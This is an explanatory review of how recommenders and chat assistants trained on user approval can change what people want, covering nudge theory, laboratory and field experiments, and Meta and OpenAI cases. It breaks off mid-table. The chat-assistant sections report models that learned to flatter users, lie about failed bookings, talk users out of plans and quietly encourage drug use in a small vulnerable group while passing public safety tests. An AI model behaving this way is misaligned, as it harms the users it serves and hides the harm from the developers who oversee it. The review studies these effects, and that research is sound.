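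Carroll and colleagues write that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that longer horizons could also let a recommender discover ways of making people addicted, which take longer to work. In one of their constructed examples, influence is impossible over one step, possible but not worthwhile over two to five, worthwhile over six to 15, and not worthwhile again from 16 onwards. In another, influence is best at every odd horizon but no even one.

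No choice of horizon therefore removes every incentive to influence people. A longer horizon accounts for the bad effects of influence only if they eventually lower the reward. Disillusioned users click less, so a click-maximizing system with a long enough horizon will take their disillusionment into account. Changing Bob doesn't lower the system's reward after the first push, so a longer horizon only strengthens the incentive to change him.

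A system's true horizon can also be longer than it appears. Suppose a recommender always shows the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and engineers keep retraining its predictions on new data. Although the recommender seems to consider one choice at a time, each round of retraining estimates the long-run value of the current policy and then improves on that policy, as a standard reinforcement learning method does. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, the recommender will reach the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session. Inaccurate predictions, changing users and adjustments for variety make this less certain in practice.

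### Asking people afterwards

Philosophers and economists faced a similar question about nudges, which change how a choice appears without removing any options, such as listing healthy food first in a cafeteria. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off for it afterwards. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, specifies that the person must make this judgement with all the relevant evidence, as much time as they need and no irrational thinking.

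These conditions already require a contested judgement. Someone might pay £140 a month into a pension and refuse to pay £200 because they care little about their retired self. A nudge towards £200 would probably pass the test if that attitude is irrational, because the test removes irrational attitudes, but would probably fail if the attitude is reasonable.

A more serious objection is that a nudge can change the values people judge it by. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers to stay child-free but knows that, if they adopted, they would bond with the child and prefer life as a parent. If a government nudged them into adopting, they would be glad of it afterwards, so the nudge would pass the test. But the government would have overridden the values they had when they chose. The case of Bob, the conspiracy theorist, would pass the test in the same way.

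An obvious fix is to require approval both before and after the change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as generalizing this idea to long sequences of actions. The requirement protects the child-free person, but it also lets the tired Diana veto the change. Pettigrew doesn't think asking twice solves the problem. He draws on his earlier theory, in which people weigh together the values they hold at different times. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward but object that it is unclear how to set the weights. If people reset them at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce plans that they later abandon.

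Kanwal and Tran include endorsement afterwards as one of several constraints on AI systems. By itself, their version would also allow what happened to Bob, because it uses the person's final preferences. Another of their constraints would protect him, because it forbids a system from making the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate. Convincing him of a false conspiracy theory would break that rule. The rule doesn't protect Derek or the reluctant parent, since they needn't believe anything false.

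### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what they want. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip may wish they didn't, and may welcome a recommender that weakens the taste. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should study these meta-preferences, along with people's preferences about how their preferences change. They distinguish permissible change from manipulation.

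This approach can explain why a recommender should help one person give up gossip and leave another alone, even if their clicks are identical. But a system can influence meta-preferences too, as when Bob comes to like conspiracy theories and to want to keep liking them. The economist David George argued in 2001 that most changes affect only ordinary preferences, and that people can still judge a change as long as their higher-level preferences don't change with it. The gossip reader meets that condition, but Bob doesn't, because his higher-level preferences changed too.

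Kanwal and Tran call their constraints "meta-preferences", but designers would impose them, and a given user may not share them. One constraint limits the conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. A system could meet this limit by helping someone live up to their commitments, or by persuading them to drop the commitments they find hardest to keep. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints are normative choices and that others are possible.

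### Legitimate ways to change

Another approach is to judge how the change came about, rather than ask any version of the person whether it was good. Suppose two people come to love jazz. One suspected it was worth learning to like and spent weeks listening and going to concerts. The other joined a cult that used drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Only the second change seems objectionable, plausibly because the first person directed the process and could have stopped at any point.

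This standard can allow people to grow. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Reward lock-in would violate the second requirement even if it kept someone's preferences stable.

Recommenders are a hard case because they neither coerce people nor give them full control. Someone who discovers jazz through a video feed can close the app at any time, but didn't set out to change their tastes and may not notice the change. The best objection to the standard is that the freedom to stop protects only people who still want to stop. For example, Bob could turn off his recommendations after the first push, but by then he wants more of them.

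*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recommends that the more strongly a system shapes preferences, the more its designers should ensure that people endorse the changes on reflection, can contest and reverse them, and are doing well by independent measures of well-being. The independent measures matter most because a system that strongly shapes preferences can also lead people to endorse the changes.

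Applying any of these standards requires knowing why someone's preferences changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, includes a rubric for spotting responses that change users' moral judgements in ways that don't reflect their "authentic values". Whoever applies the rubric needs some idea of what those values are. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes two groups of participants whose moral decisions became simpler over time, based on fewer features of each case. An AI system should arguably follow their earlier decisions if they had stopped thinking about all the information, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them.

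## What experiments on people show about recommendations and preferences

The problem of judging a change in preferences arises only if recommendations change what people want, which most of the simulations assumed. Experiments on people have mostly measured the ratings people give while they can see a predicted rating, or the choices they make while a system is running. Showing a lasting change requires checking what people choose or believe after the influence has stopped, and only a few experiments have done this.

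### Ratings that follow the prediction

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested how displayed predictions affect people's own ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. In one experiment, users re-rated films while the site displayed predictions that sometimes differed from their earlier ratings. Their new ratings were generally consistent with the old ones but tended to move towards the false prediction, in some cases changing from negative to positive or the reverse. In another, users rating films for the first time tended to rate towards the prediction, whether or not the experimenters had skewed it. Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* adds that users said they were dissatisfied with inaccurate predictions. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, concluded that a system that deceives users can influence them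 in the short term but loses their trust in the long term.

People who re-rate a film have to remember how much they liked it, so a false predicted rating might distort their memory rather than their taste. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, avoided this problem by having people rate something they had just watched. They showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known sitcom and gave some of them a made-up prediction of how they would rate it, either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, supposedly from a recommender. Before watching, some people saw the high number, some saw the low number and some saw no number, and their average ratings were 3.48, 2.78 and 3.22 respectively. The difference between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

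The number affected ratings about as much when people saw it only after the episode had ended (3.43 against 2.88). It can't have changed how much they enjoyed the episode while watching, so it probably affected how they turned the experience into a rating. The gap was only 0.25 points among participants who were told that the recommender was an early test version. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people discount a system they trust less. That is plausible, but judging by the published averages and spreads, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

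A second experiment, with 197 people, used a working recommender. It picked a show that each person hadn't seen, then displayed its real prediction, a number 1.5 points too high, a number 1.5 points too low, or no number. Ratings were 0.40 points above the real prediction in the "too high" group and 0.12 points below it in the "too low" group, a gap of 0.53 standard deviations. Showing the real prediction didn't change the average rating compared with showing no number. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each point of distortion in the displayed number moved their ratings by about 0.35 points. The effect varied a lot between people, and a few people's ratings moved slightly in the opposite direction.

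### Did the displayed number make people easier to predict?

The figures that Adomavicius and colleagues published allow a rough check on whether displaying predictions makes a recommender look more accurate, because some participants saw the recommender's real prediction and others saw none. The average squared error is the square of the average gap between rating and prediction, plus the square of the spread around it:

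| | Average gap | Spread (standard deviation) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV shows, no number displayed | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| TV shows, real prediction displayed | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Jokes, no number displayed | −0.04 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Jokes, real prediction displayed | −0.20 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Displaying the prediction made no real difference to the prediction error for TV shows and reduced it by about 14% for jokes. The 14% is uncertain because the jokes shown without a prediction always came last, and only about half of the participants rated any of them.

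The reduction is also much smaller than one would expect from the 0.35 figure. If people averaged their own opinion with the displayed number, giving the number a weight of 0.35, every gap would shrink by 35% and the squared error by 58%. A false number evidently moves ratings up or down without making people agree with the software much more closely. So false numbers distort a recommender's data here more than they would improve its measured accuracy.

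The distortion is hard to remove afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting the ratings with an algorithm was "very problematic", probably because the effect varies so much between users and between items. Changing how the site displays predictions worked better. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) say that distorted ratings contaminate the data the recommender learns from next.

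The journal version of the 2011 paper, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), treats the displayed number as an anchor for a preference that the viewer constructs on the spot. The experiments can't distinguish such a change in preference from a change in how people use a five-star scale. It would help to ask the same people a week later, with no number on the screen, whether they wanted to watch another episode.

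Recommendations also affect choices. In two experiments, one with backpacks and one with hotels, people's choices shifted towards options with features closer to those of the software's suggestion, even when that suggestion was random.

### A system trained to steer people

Unlike the experiments above, the one in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used a system that had learned how to influence people. Participants repeatedly chose between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right, and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. The system tried to make them prefer one square, the target. Before each choice, it decided which squares would earn a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't simply assign more to the target.

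The researchers trained the system in two stages:

1. They trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game.
2. A reinforcement learning system then practised against the imitation, earning a point whenever it chose the target.

They then tested the system on 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time. With equal rewards on both sides, one would expect about 50%. The system had reached 76% against the imitation, so most of its effect carried over to real people.

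In simulations, the system tended to assign rewards to the target when the player was about to pick it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to pick that one. Suppose a player picks the target 70 times and collects 20 rewards, and picks the other square 30 times and collects 3. The target rewarded 29% of the player's picks and the other square 10%, so it is sensible for the player to prefer the target, even though this evidence is misleading.

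The experiment is the clearest demonstration that a machine can learn to steer people from records of past behaviour, without interacting with anyone during training. The training resembles Carroll and colleagues' work with simulated users. Steering also makes the players more predictable, since always predicting "target" would be right 70% of the time rather than 50%. But the players presumably wanted rewards throughout. The system changed their beliefs about the squares, and nothing suggests that they would still favour the target in a new game.

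Dezfouli and colleagues also steered people in a test of impulse control and in a game about sharing money. In the money game, they trained one version of the system to produce fair outcomes instead of unfair ones. All three tasks are far simpler than a video service, where the system would need a strategy for choosing among millions of items and would rarely have as much control over the consequences of a choice.

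### When a choice only reveals a preference

Psychologists have long argued that choosing something makes people like it more. If so, a recommender could change people's tastes just by deciding which choices they make. The usual evidence comes from the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists call this widening gap the "spreading of alternatives".

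In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this would happen even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are noisy, so people rarely like two items equally even when they give them the same rating, and their choice shows which one they liked more all along.

Suppose someone rates two albums 7 out of 10, and each album is equally likely to be worth 6 or 8 to them. If the albums differ, the person picks the better one, and otherwise they flip a coin. The chosen album is worth 8 in three cases out of four, or 7.5 on average, and the rejected one is worth 6.5 on average. If the person rates the albums again and the new ratings are right on average, the chosen album will score one point higher than the rejected one, even though the person likes both as much as before.

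Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, ran a fuller version of this calculation by simulating participants whose true preferences never changed. They found the same spread. It was large after difficult choices and barely noticeable after easy ones, as the psychological theory also predicts. That match helps explain why the flaw went unnoticed for half a century.

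A recommender's engineers can make the same mistake. If a viewer picks one of two equally rated shows and later rates it higher, the engineers may conclude that watching the show created the preference, when the viewer already had it before clicking.

Researchers have tried several ways around the problem:

- *Choosing last.* A comparison group rates the items twice and only then chooses. Any spread between their two ratings must come from the flaw, because they hadn't yet chosen anything. Researchers subtract it from the spread in the ordinary experiment.
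- *Choosing blind.* Tali Sharot and colleagues flashed nonsense strings on a screen for two thousandths of a second and asked people to choose between two holiday destinations supposedly hidden in them. Such a choice can't reveal a preference. People still rated the destination they thought they had picked more highly afterwards. As *I Choose, Therefore I Like* notes, this didn't happen when they believed that a computer had chosen for them.
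- *Choosing indirectly.* Two equally rated items each go up against a third item, one that the person likes more and one that they like less. The first therefore tends to lose and the second to win, without a direct choice between them. Izuma and Murayama think this reduces the problem without eliminating it, because experimenters usually discard the cases where people choose unexpectedly. The effect survived an analysis that kept those cases.

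Chen and Risen's first experiment with the choosing-last design found no effect beyond what the flaw would produce, and their second found an effect that was only marginally significant. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies with sound designs and got an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier analysis of 18 studies had estimated the effect at 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 means that a random score from the choice condition is higher than a random score from the comparison condition about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

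Later evidence conflicts. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, analysed experiments designed to avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested whether merely choosing an option makes it more desirable later, even if the choice carried no information. They point out that such an effect would be a problem for economists who estimate preferences from choices. It would be a problem for recommenders for the same reason. Their large, pre-registered online experiment on risky decisions with real incentives found no support for the effect.

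Both results could be right. Many of the positive studies asked people how much they liked things such as holidays, and their answers had no consequences for them, whereas Alós-Ferrer and Granic used incentives. If the effect is limited to what people say about their tastes, it matters more for a service that learns from ratings than for one that learns from purchases.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Sharot and colleagues retested people three years later, but Izuma and Murayama note that Sharot's team reported no significant difference from the choosing-last condition in that retest.

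### Preferring what one was told one chose

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers give people false information about their own choices. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the original 2005 experiment, in which Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. In some trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead, and participants could be led to give reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

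In a later experiment, participants chose between the same pairs a second time and then rated the faces individually. After a swap, they were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected, and they also rated it as more attractive.

Chen and Risen's objection can't explain this result. The first choice revealed a preference for the face the person actually picked, so people should have chosen the same face again, but they shifted toward the other one. The experiment also measured a later choice without any manipulation, which few of the other experiments did. However, it covered only preferences between strangers' faces in a single session, and people probably hold those less firmly than their preferences in music or politics.

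If a person came to agree with a preference learner's mistaken record of their choices, they would choose in line with it the next time, and the learner would count that as a correct prediction.

### Experiments on real feeds

The best-established effect on real platforms is that people consume more of what a service recommends. In a pre-registered field experiment on MovieLens, recommending a film increased the chance that users watched it by more than exposure alone would explain. Users also watched more of the films they expected to be good and felt less uncertain about. Recommendations may therefore work partly by informing users about films rather than by changing their tastes.

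Experiments on social media feeds have mostly measured political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave more than 20,000 consenting users of each of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed in place of the usual ranked one. They published the results in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But after three months, the researchers found no significant change in users' polarization, political knowledge, or other main attitudes. The Facebook experiment that cut content from like-minded sources by a third, run during the same election, did not change attitudes either.

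An experiment on X had a different result. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, for example on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. It did not significantly affect which party they identified with or how they felt about the other side. Switching from ranked to chronological had no comparable effect on opinions.

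Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by what users did while the ranking was on. It showed them more conservative activists, and they followed some of those accounts and kept following them after the ranking was off. This changes how the Facebook and Instagram results should be read, because those experiments removed the ranking for people who had used it for years. If the ranking's effects last after it is removed, removing it would change little, even if it had affected people a lot.

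The X experiment is the best field evidence of a persistent effect, but it doesn't isolate a change in preferences. Someone who follows new accounts keeps seeing different posts, so their opinions may depend on continuing to see them. To test this, the researchers would also have to remove those accounts and see whether the opinions reverted.

Naijia Liu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), they report four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. Some participants got ideologically balanced recommendations and others got heavily slanted ones. The slant had limited effects on people's policy attitudes, and Liu and colleagues found no consistent evidence of algorithmic polarization. They argue that the burden of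 proof now lies with those who say that recommendations polarize people. They also say that practical constraints limit how small an effect an academic experiment can detect.

Political attitudes are only part of what people want, and possibly one of the more stable parts. None of these experiments tested whether a feed can give someone a taste for celebrity gossip or chess videos. A null result about polarization counts against Russell's political examples but leaves most of his claim untested.

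### Amazon's readers

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) comes closest to measuring whether a commercial recommender has made people's behaviour more settled. It uses book ratings to examine whether it became harder for Amazon's customers to change their preferences between 1998 and 2018. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, is meant to capture how much effort a user must make before the system recognizes that their preferences have changed. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) introduced the measure in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* and illustrated it with MovieLens data.

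The calculation starts with a score for a reader's interest in a category, such as thrillers, during a given period:

c = Σ m × r

Here r is the reader's rating of a book, m is how well the book fits the category on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over the books rated in that period. The software computes a moving average of c and sets thresholds two standard deviations above and below it. A reader counts as having changed preference when c rises above the upper threshold and later falls below the lower one. The Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores between those two crossings, so a reader who gives many thrillers good ratings while moving away from the category has a high barrier.

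Rystrøm began with about 51 million ratings by 15 million people. Only about 51,000 of them had rated enough books and changed preference in the required way. He found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years, after adjusting for how many books each person rated during the change and for differences between people and between categories.

The trend is statistically clear, but its cause is uncertain because there was no comparison group without recommendations, and Amazon's customers, catalogue and reviewing habits all changed over those two decades. The formula is also sensitive to the general level of ratings. If every reader gave ratings 10% higher in the same pattern, the scores and both thresholds would rise by 10% and the crossings would happen at the same moments. The barrier would then be 10% higher, even though leaving a category had become no harder. Higher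 ratings are unlikely to explain the whole 43% rise, since the average would have to go from 3.5 stars to a perfect 5. A change in how well books match their categories would have a similar effect on the barrier.

The measure also excludes the readers who matter most to the hypothesis, because a reader completely trapped by recommendations would never cross the lower threshold and so would never enter the data. Rystrøm says that the study provides no "smoking gun". He notes that ratings are a small part of what Amazon learns from, that the early years contain few observations, and that the results apply only to very active reviewers.

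Rystrøm describes a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender. They found that the films it showed users became slightly less diverse over time, but the narrowing was smaller for users who followed the recommendations than for those who didn't. People can evidently narrow their choices with little influence from a recommender, so researchers need this kind of comparison before they can attribute a trend like the one at Amazon to the software.

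### Would gains from steering be lost in the noise?

According to the sceptical argument in the Effective Altruism Forum post, any gain from changing people would be tiny compared with random noise and the gain from matching their existing tastes. Suppose a viewer clicks on 5% of random videos and 15% of well-matched ones, and that a few months of steering would raise the 15% to 15.3%. Matching adds 10 percentage points and steering adds 0.3. Over 1,000 recommendations, steering would add three clicks, while the total would vary by about 11 either way by chance. A system that learned from this viewer alone would be very unlikely to detect the benefit.

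The argument is weaker for a platform that pools its data, because it can detect much smaller effects of steering than outside researchers can. Suppose click rates vary between viewers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the platform compares a version that steers with one that doesn't, using a million viewers for each. The typical error in the difference between the two averages is about 0.014 points, so a gain of 0.3 points would be easy to detect. With 5,000 viewers in each group, as in a good academic experiment, the typical error is 0.2 points, and researchers would probably miss the same gain.

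This doesn't show that any such gain exists. The company would also need a version that happened to steer people, and a comparison long enough for the benefit to appear. The sceptic is probably right about a young service with poor recommendations, where better matching can bring much larger gains. Once a service matches people's tastes about as well as its data allow, small gains from other sources matter more.

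Short experiments can also miss slow effects. Suppose a feed moves an attitude by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After three months the shift would be 0.03, but a trial with 5,000 people in each group could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.06 or more. If the shift kept accumulating, it would reach 0.6 after five years, which is about as large as the effect of a fake rating on a sitcom. It might equally level off or fade as people get used to things, so multiplying a monthly figure by 60 does not provide evidence of a long-term effect. The trials rule out large, fast effects on the attitudes they measured, but provide little evidence about slow ones.

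Most trials also change the feeds of only a small group of users. If ranking affects what publishers produce or what a user's friends talk about, those effects reach the treatment and control groups equally, so comparing the groups doesn't measure them. These effects could be larger than the direct ones or could offset them.

### Whether systems profit from changing people

There is good evidence that recommendations and displayed predictions shift ratings and choices while people can see them. The evidence for lasting change is more limited and comes mainly from second choices in the laboratory and the accounts that X users kept following. The sleep reminders on a short-video platform also increased late-night viewing for weeks, but the recommender kept adapting, which may partly explain why the effect lasted.

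None of these experiments shows that a deployed system gained by changing what people want. On X, ranking raised engagement and changed users' opinions, but the increase in engagement could have come entirely from posts that suited users' existing tastes, with the change in opinions as a by-product. Dezfouli and colleagues' system did gain by influencing people, because they rewarded it for doing so.

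A platform could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning new users to a personalized feed or a random one for several months, then giving everyone the same fixed feed for a week. If the personalized group clicked more on the fixed feed, or if a model trained only on data from before the experiment predicted their clicks better than the random group's, then the earlier recommendations would have made them easier to satisfy or to predict. The platform would also have to include the people who quit, since a random feed would drive many away and those who stayed might be unusually easy to please.

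## Chat assistants trained on their users' approval

A chat assistant has many more ways to win approval than a recommender, because it writes each answer for the person who will judge it, while a recommender can only choose among existing videos or posts. Developers train assistants mainly on paid raters' comparisons of two answers to the same question and on the reactions of ordinary users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or carry on talking. Training then makes the assistant give more of the kinds of answer that people rated highly. Users of the new version supply the next round of ratings, after months of reading the old version's answers.

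Suppose someone regularly asks an assistant about their plans to open a café. The assistant could win more approval in three ways that have nothing to do with better advice:

- *Sycophancy.* The user already enjoys praise, so the assistant praises the plans.
- *Deception.* The user wants correct figures, and the assistant says it has checked them when it hasn't.
- *Preference change.* After months of praise, the user comes to dislike criticism, and gives a thumbs-down to frank answers they would once have welcomed.

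Only preference change creates the preference that the next ratings measure. It counts as user tampering if the system changes the preference as a means to more reward. The number of thumbs-ups can be the same in all three cases. A developer could detect deception by telling the user the truth about the figures and seeing whether they still approve. The developer could detect preference change by asking the user to rate the same set of answers in January and again in June.

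### Training on live conversations

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new version, engineers sampled recent conversations and annotators picked the more engaging of two replies. The engineers fitted a reward model to those picks, then trained the chat model to score well on it. They also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, and one of them raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%.

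The preferences the engineers measured kept changing. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted the annotators' choices 72.5% of the time on its latest batch of data, but only 57.2% of the time on the next batch, a month later. The annotators' tastes may have changed, but so had the conversations and the replies they were comparing. Real users also engaged less with one version that had beaten its predecessors by a wide margin according to a reward model.

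### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what an assistant might learn from users' approval alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its answers. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations with a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only separate good and bad examples rather than pairs of answers. They repeated this until approval stopped rising, in four settings:

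| Setting | Simulated user | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and likes encouragement | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Say that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoys it if they do | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
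| Politics | Reveals a political opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The therapy and politics settings mostly produced sycophancy, and the booking setting produced deception. Preference change was subtler. An assistant that can't book a flight to New York can avoid a bad rating by talking the user out of wanting to go. In the advice setting, an undecided user tries smoking, enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. But Williams and colleagues built that enjoyment into the simulation, and they call the set-up unrealistic.

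The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared when they trained Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

Most real people wouldn't approve of a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from how they described themselves and encouraged them to take drugs, while behaving properly with everyone else.

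Even so few users can be enough to make targeting them worthwhile for a model trained on approval. Suppose the vulnerable 2% approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while the other 98% approve of encouragement 20% of the time and of sound advice 80% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice earns 79.0% approval, and giving everyone encouragement earns 21.4%. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving everyone else sound advice earns 80.2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart can therefore gain approval from the vulnerable users without losing any from the rest, and a developer who looks at average approval will see a rise of only 1.2 points.

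The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but they made the model look safer on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about the booking and learned to discourage users from taking the trip instead, which the filter was worse at catching.

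The public tests were also poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse on these tests than the original model, presumably because the tests included nobody like those users.

Language models played all the users in these experiments. Williams and colleagues say that repeating the work with real people would be costly and might be unethical, and nobody appears to have done so. They cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing real annotators that its wrong answers are right. That finding supports the result about deception but not the one about preference change.

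### The GPT-4o update

A similar incentive caused trouble in a real product in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April, decided within two days that the model was behaving badly, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

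The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't estimate how much each change contributed.

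Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. OpenAI released the update largely because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Since users' approval had also helped train the model, checking for approval again was unlikely to catch an error that this training had introduced.

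The episode is evidence of sycophancy, since users liked the new version immediately and had it for only a few days. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But like the final-reward objective, this weighting would also favour an assistant whose users had gradually come to want whatever it gave them.

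### How much do ratings favour agreement?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

Large collections of ratings show a weaker pattern. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets. In one, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The difference was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

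Raters' preference for agreeable answers depended on who was rating and why. When users made moral claims that were wrong, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, whereas annotators recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer can therefore reduce pressure towards sycophancy by choosing different raters.

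Training can amplify a slight bias. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained small assistants using a language model's grades of their answers. The model graded for qualities such as supportiveness or social harmony, or for the opposite qualities. After 10 training steps, assistants rewarded for the pleasant qualities agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those rewarded for the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 3 points. The researchers had picked 20 qualities that seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen qualities had mixed effects.

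Thumbs-up ratings also miss harms that users don't notice. *Who's in Charge?* analyses more than 500,000 interactions rated by users of Anthropic's assistant Claude. Software flagged interactions in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make their moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depended on their values, for instance by scripting their messages to a partner. Each kind of flagged interaction received thumbs-ups more often than average.

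The pattern was different among users who showed signs of actual harm. Those who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average, but users who had acted against their own values gave far fewer, often because they already regretted it. Some had sent a message the assistant drafted and then told the assistant "it wasn't me".

These are correlations among people who chose to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The study also tested a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers did not much change how common disempowering answers were. A developer can evidently do better than relying on raw thumbs-ups, but this model didn't correct the problem.

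### What people want after weeks of use

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to detect preference change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of an assistant, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers added or subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity to create versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking.

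In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But at the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no significant effect on this intention a month later.

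People therefore came to want the assistant more while finding the conversations less appealing. How well a warm assistant scores would then depend on what the developer measures. It would do well in ratings from first conversations and less well in ratings after a month. If people act on their stated intentions, it could do increasingly well on a count of return visits.

In a 28-day trial by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. The share who would choose an AI changed as follows:

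| Topics | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
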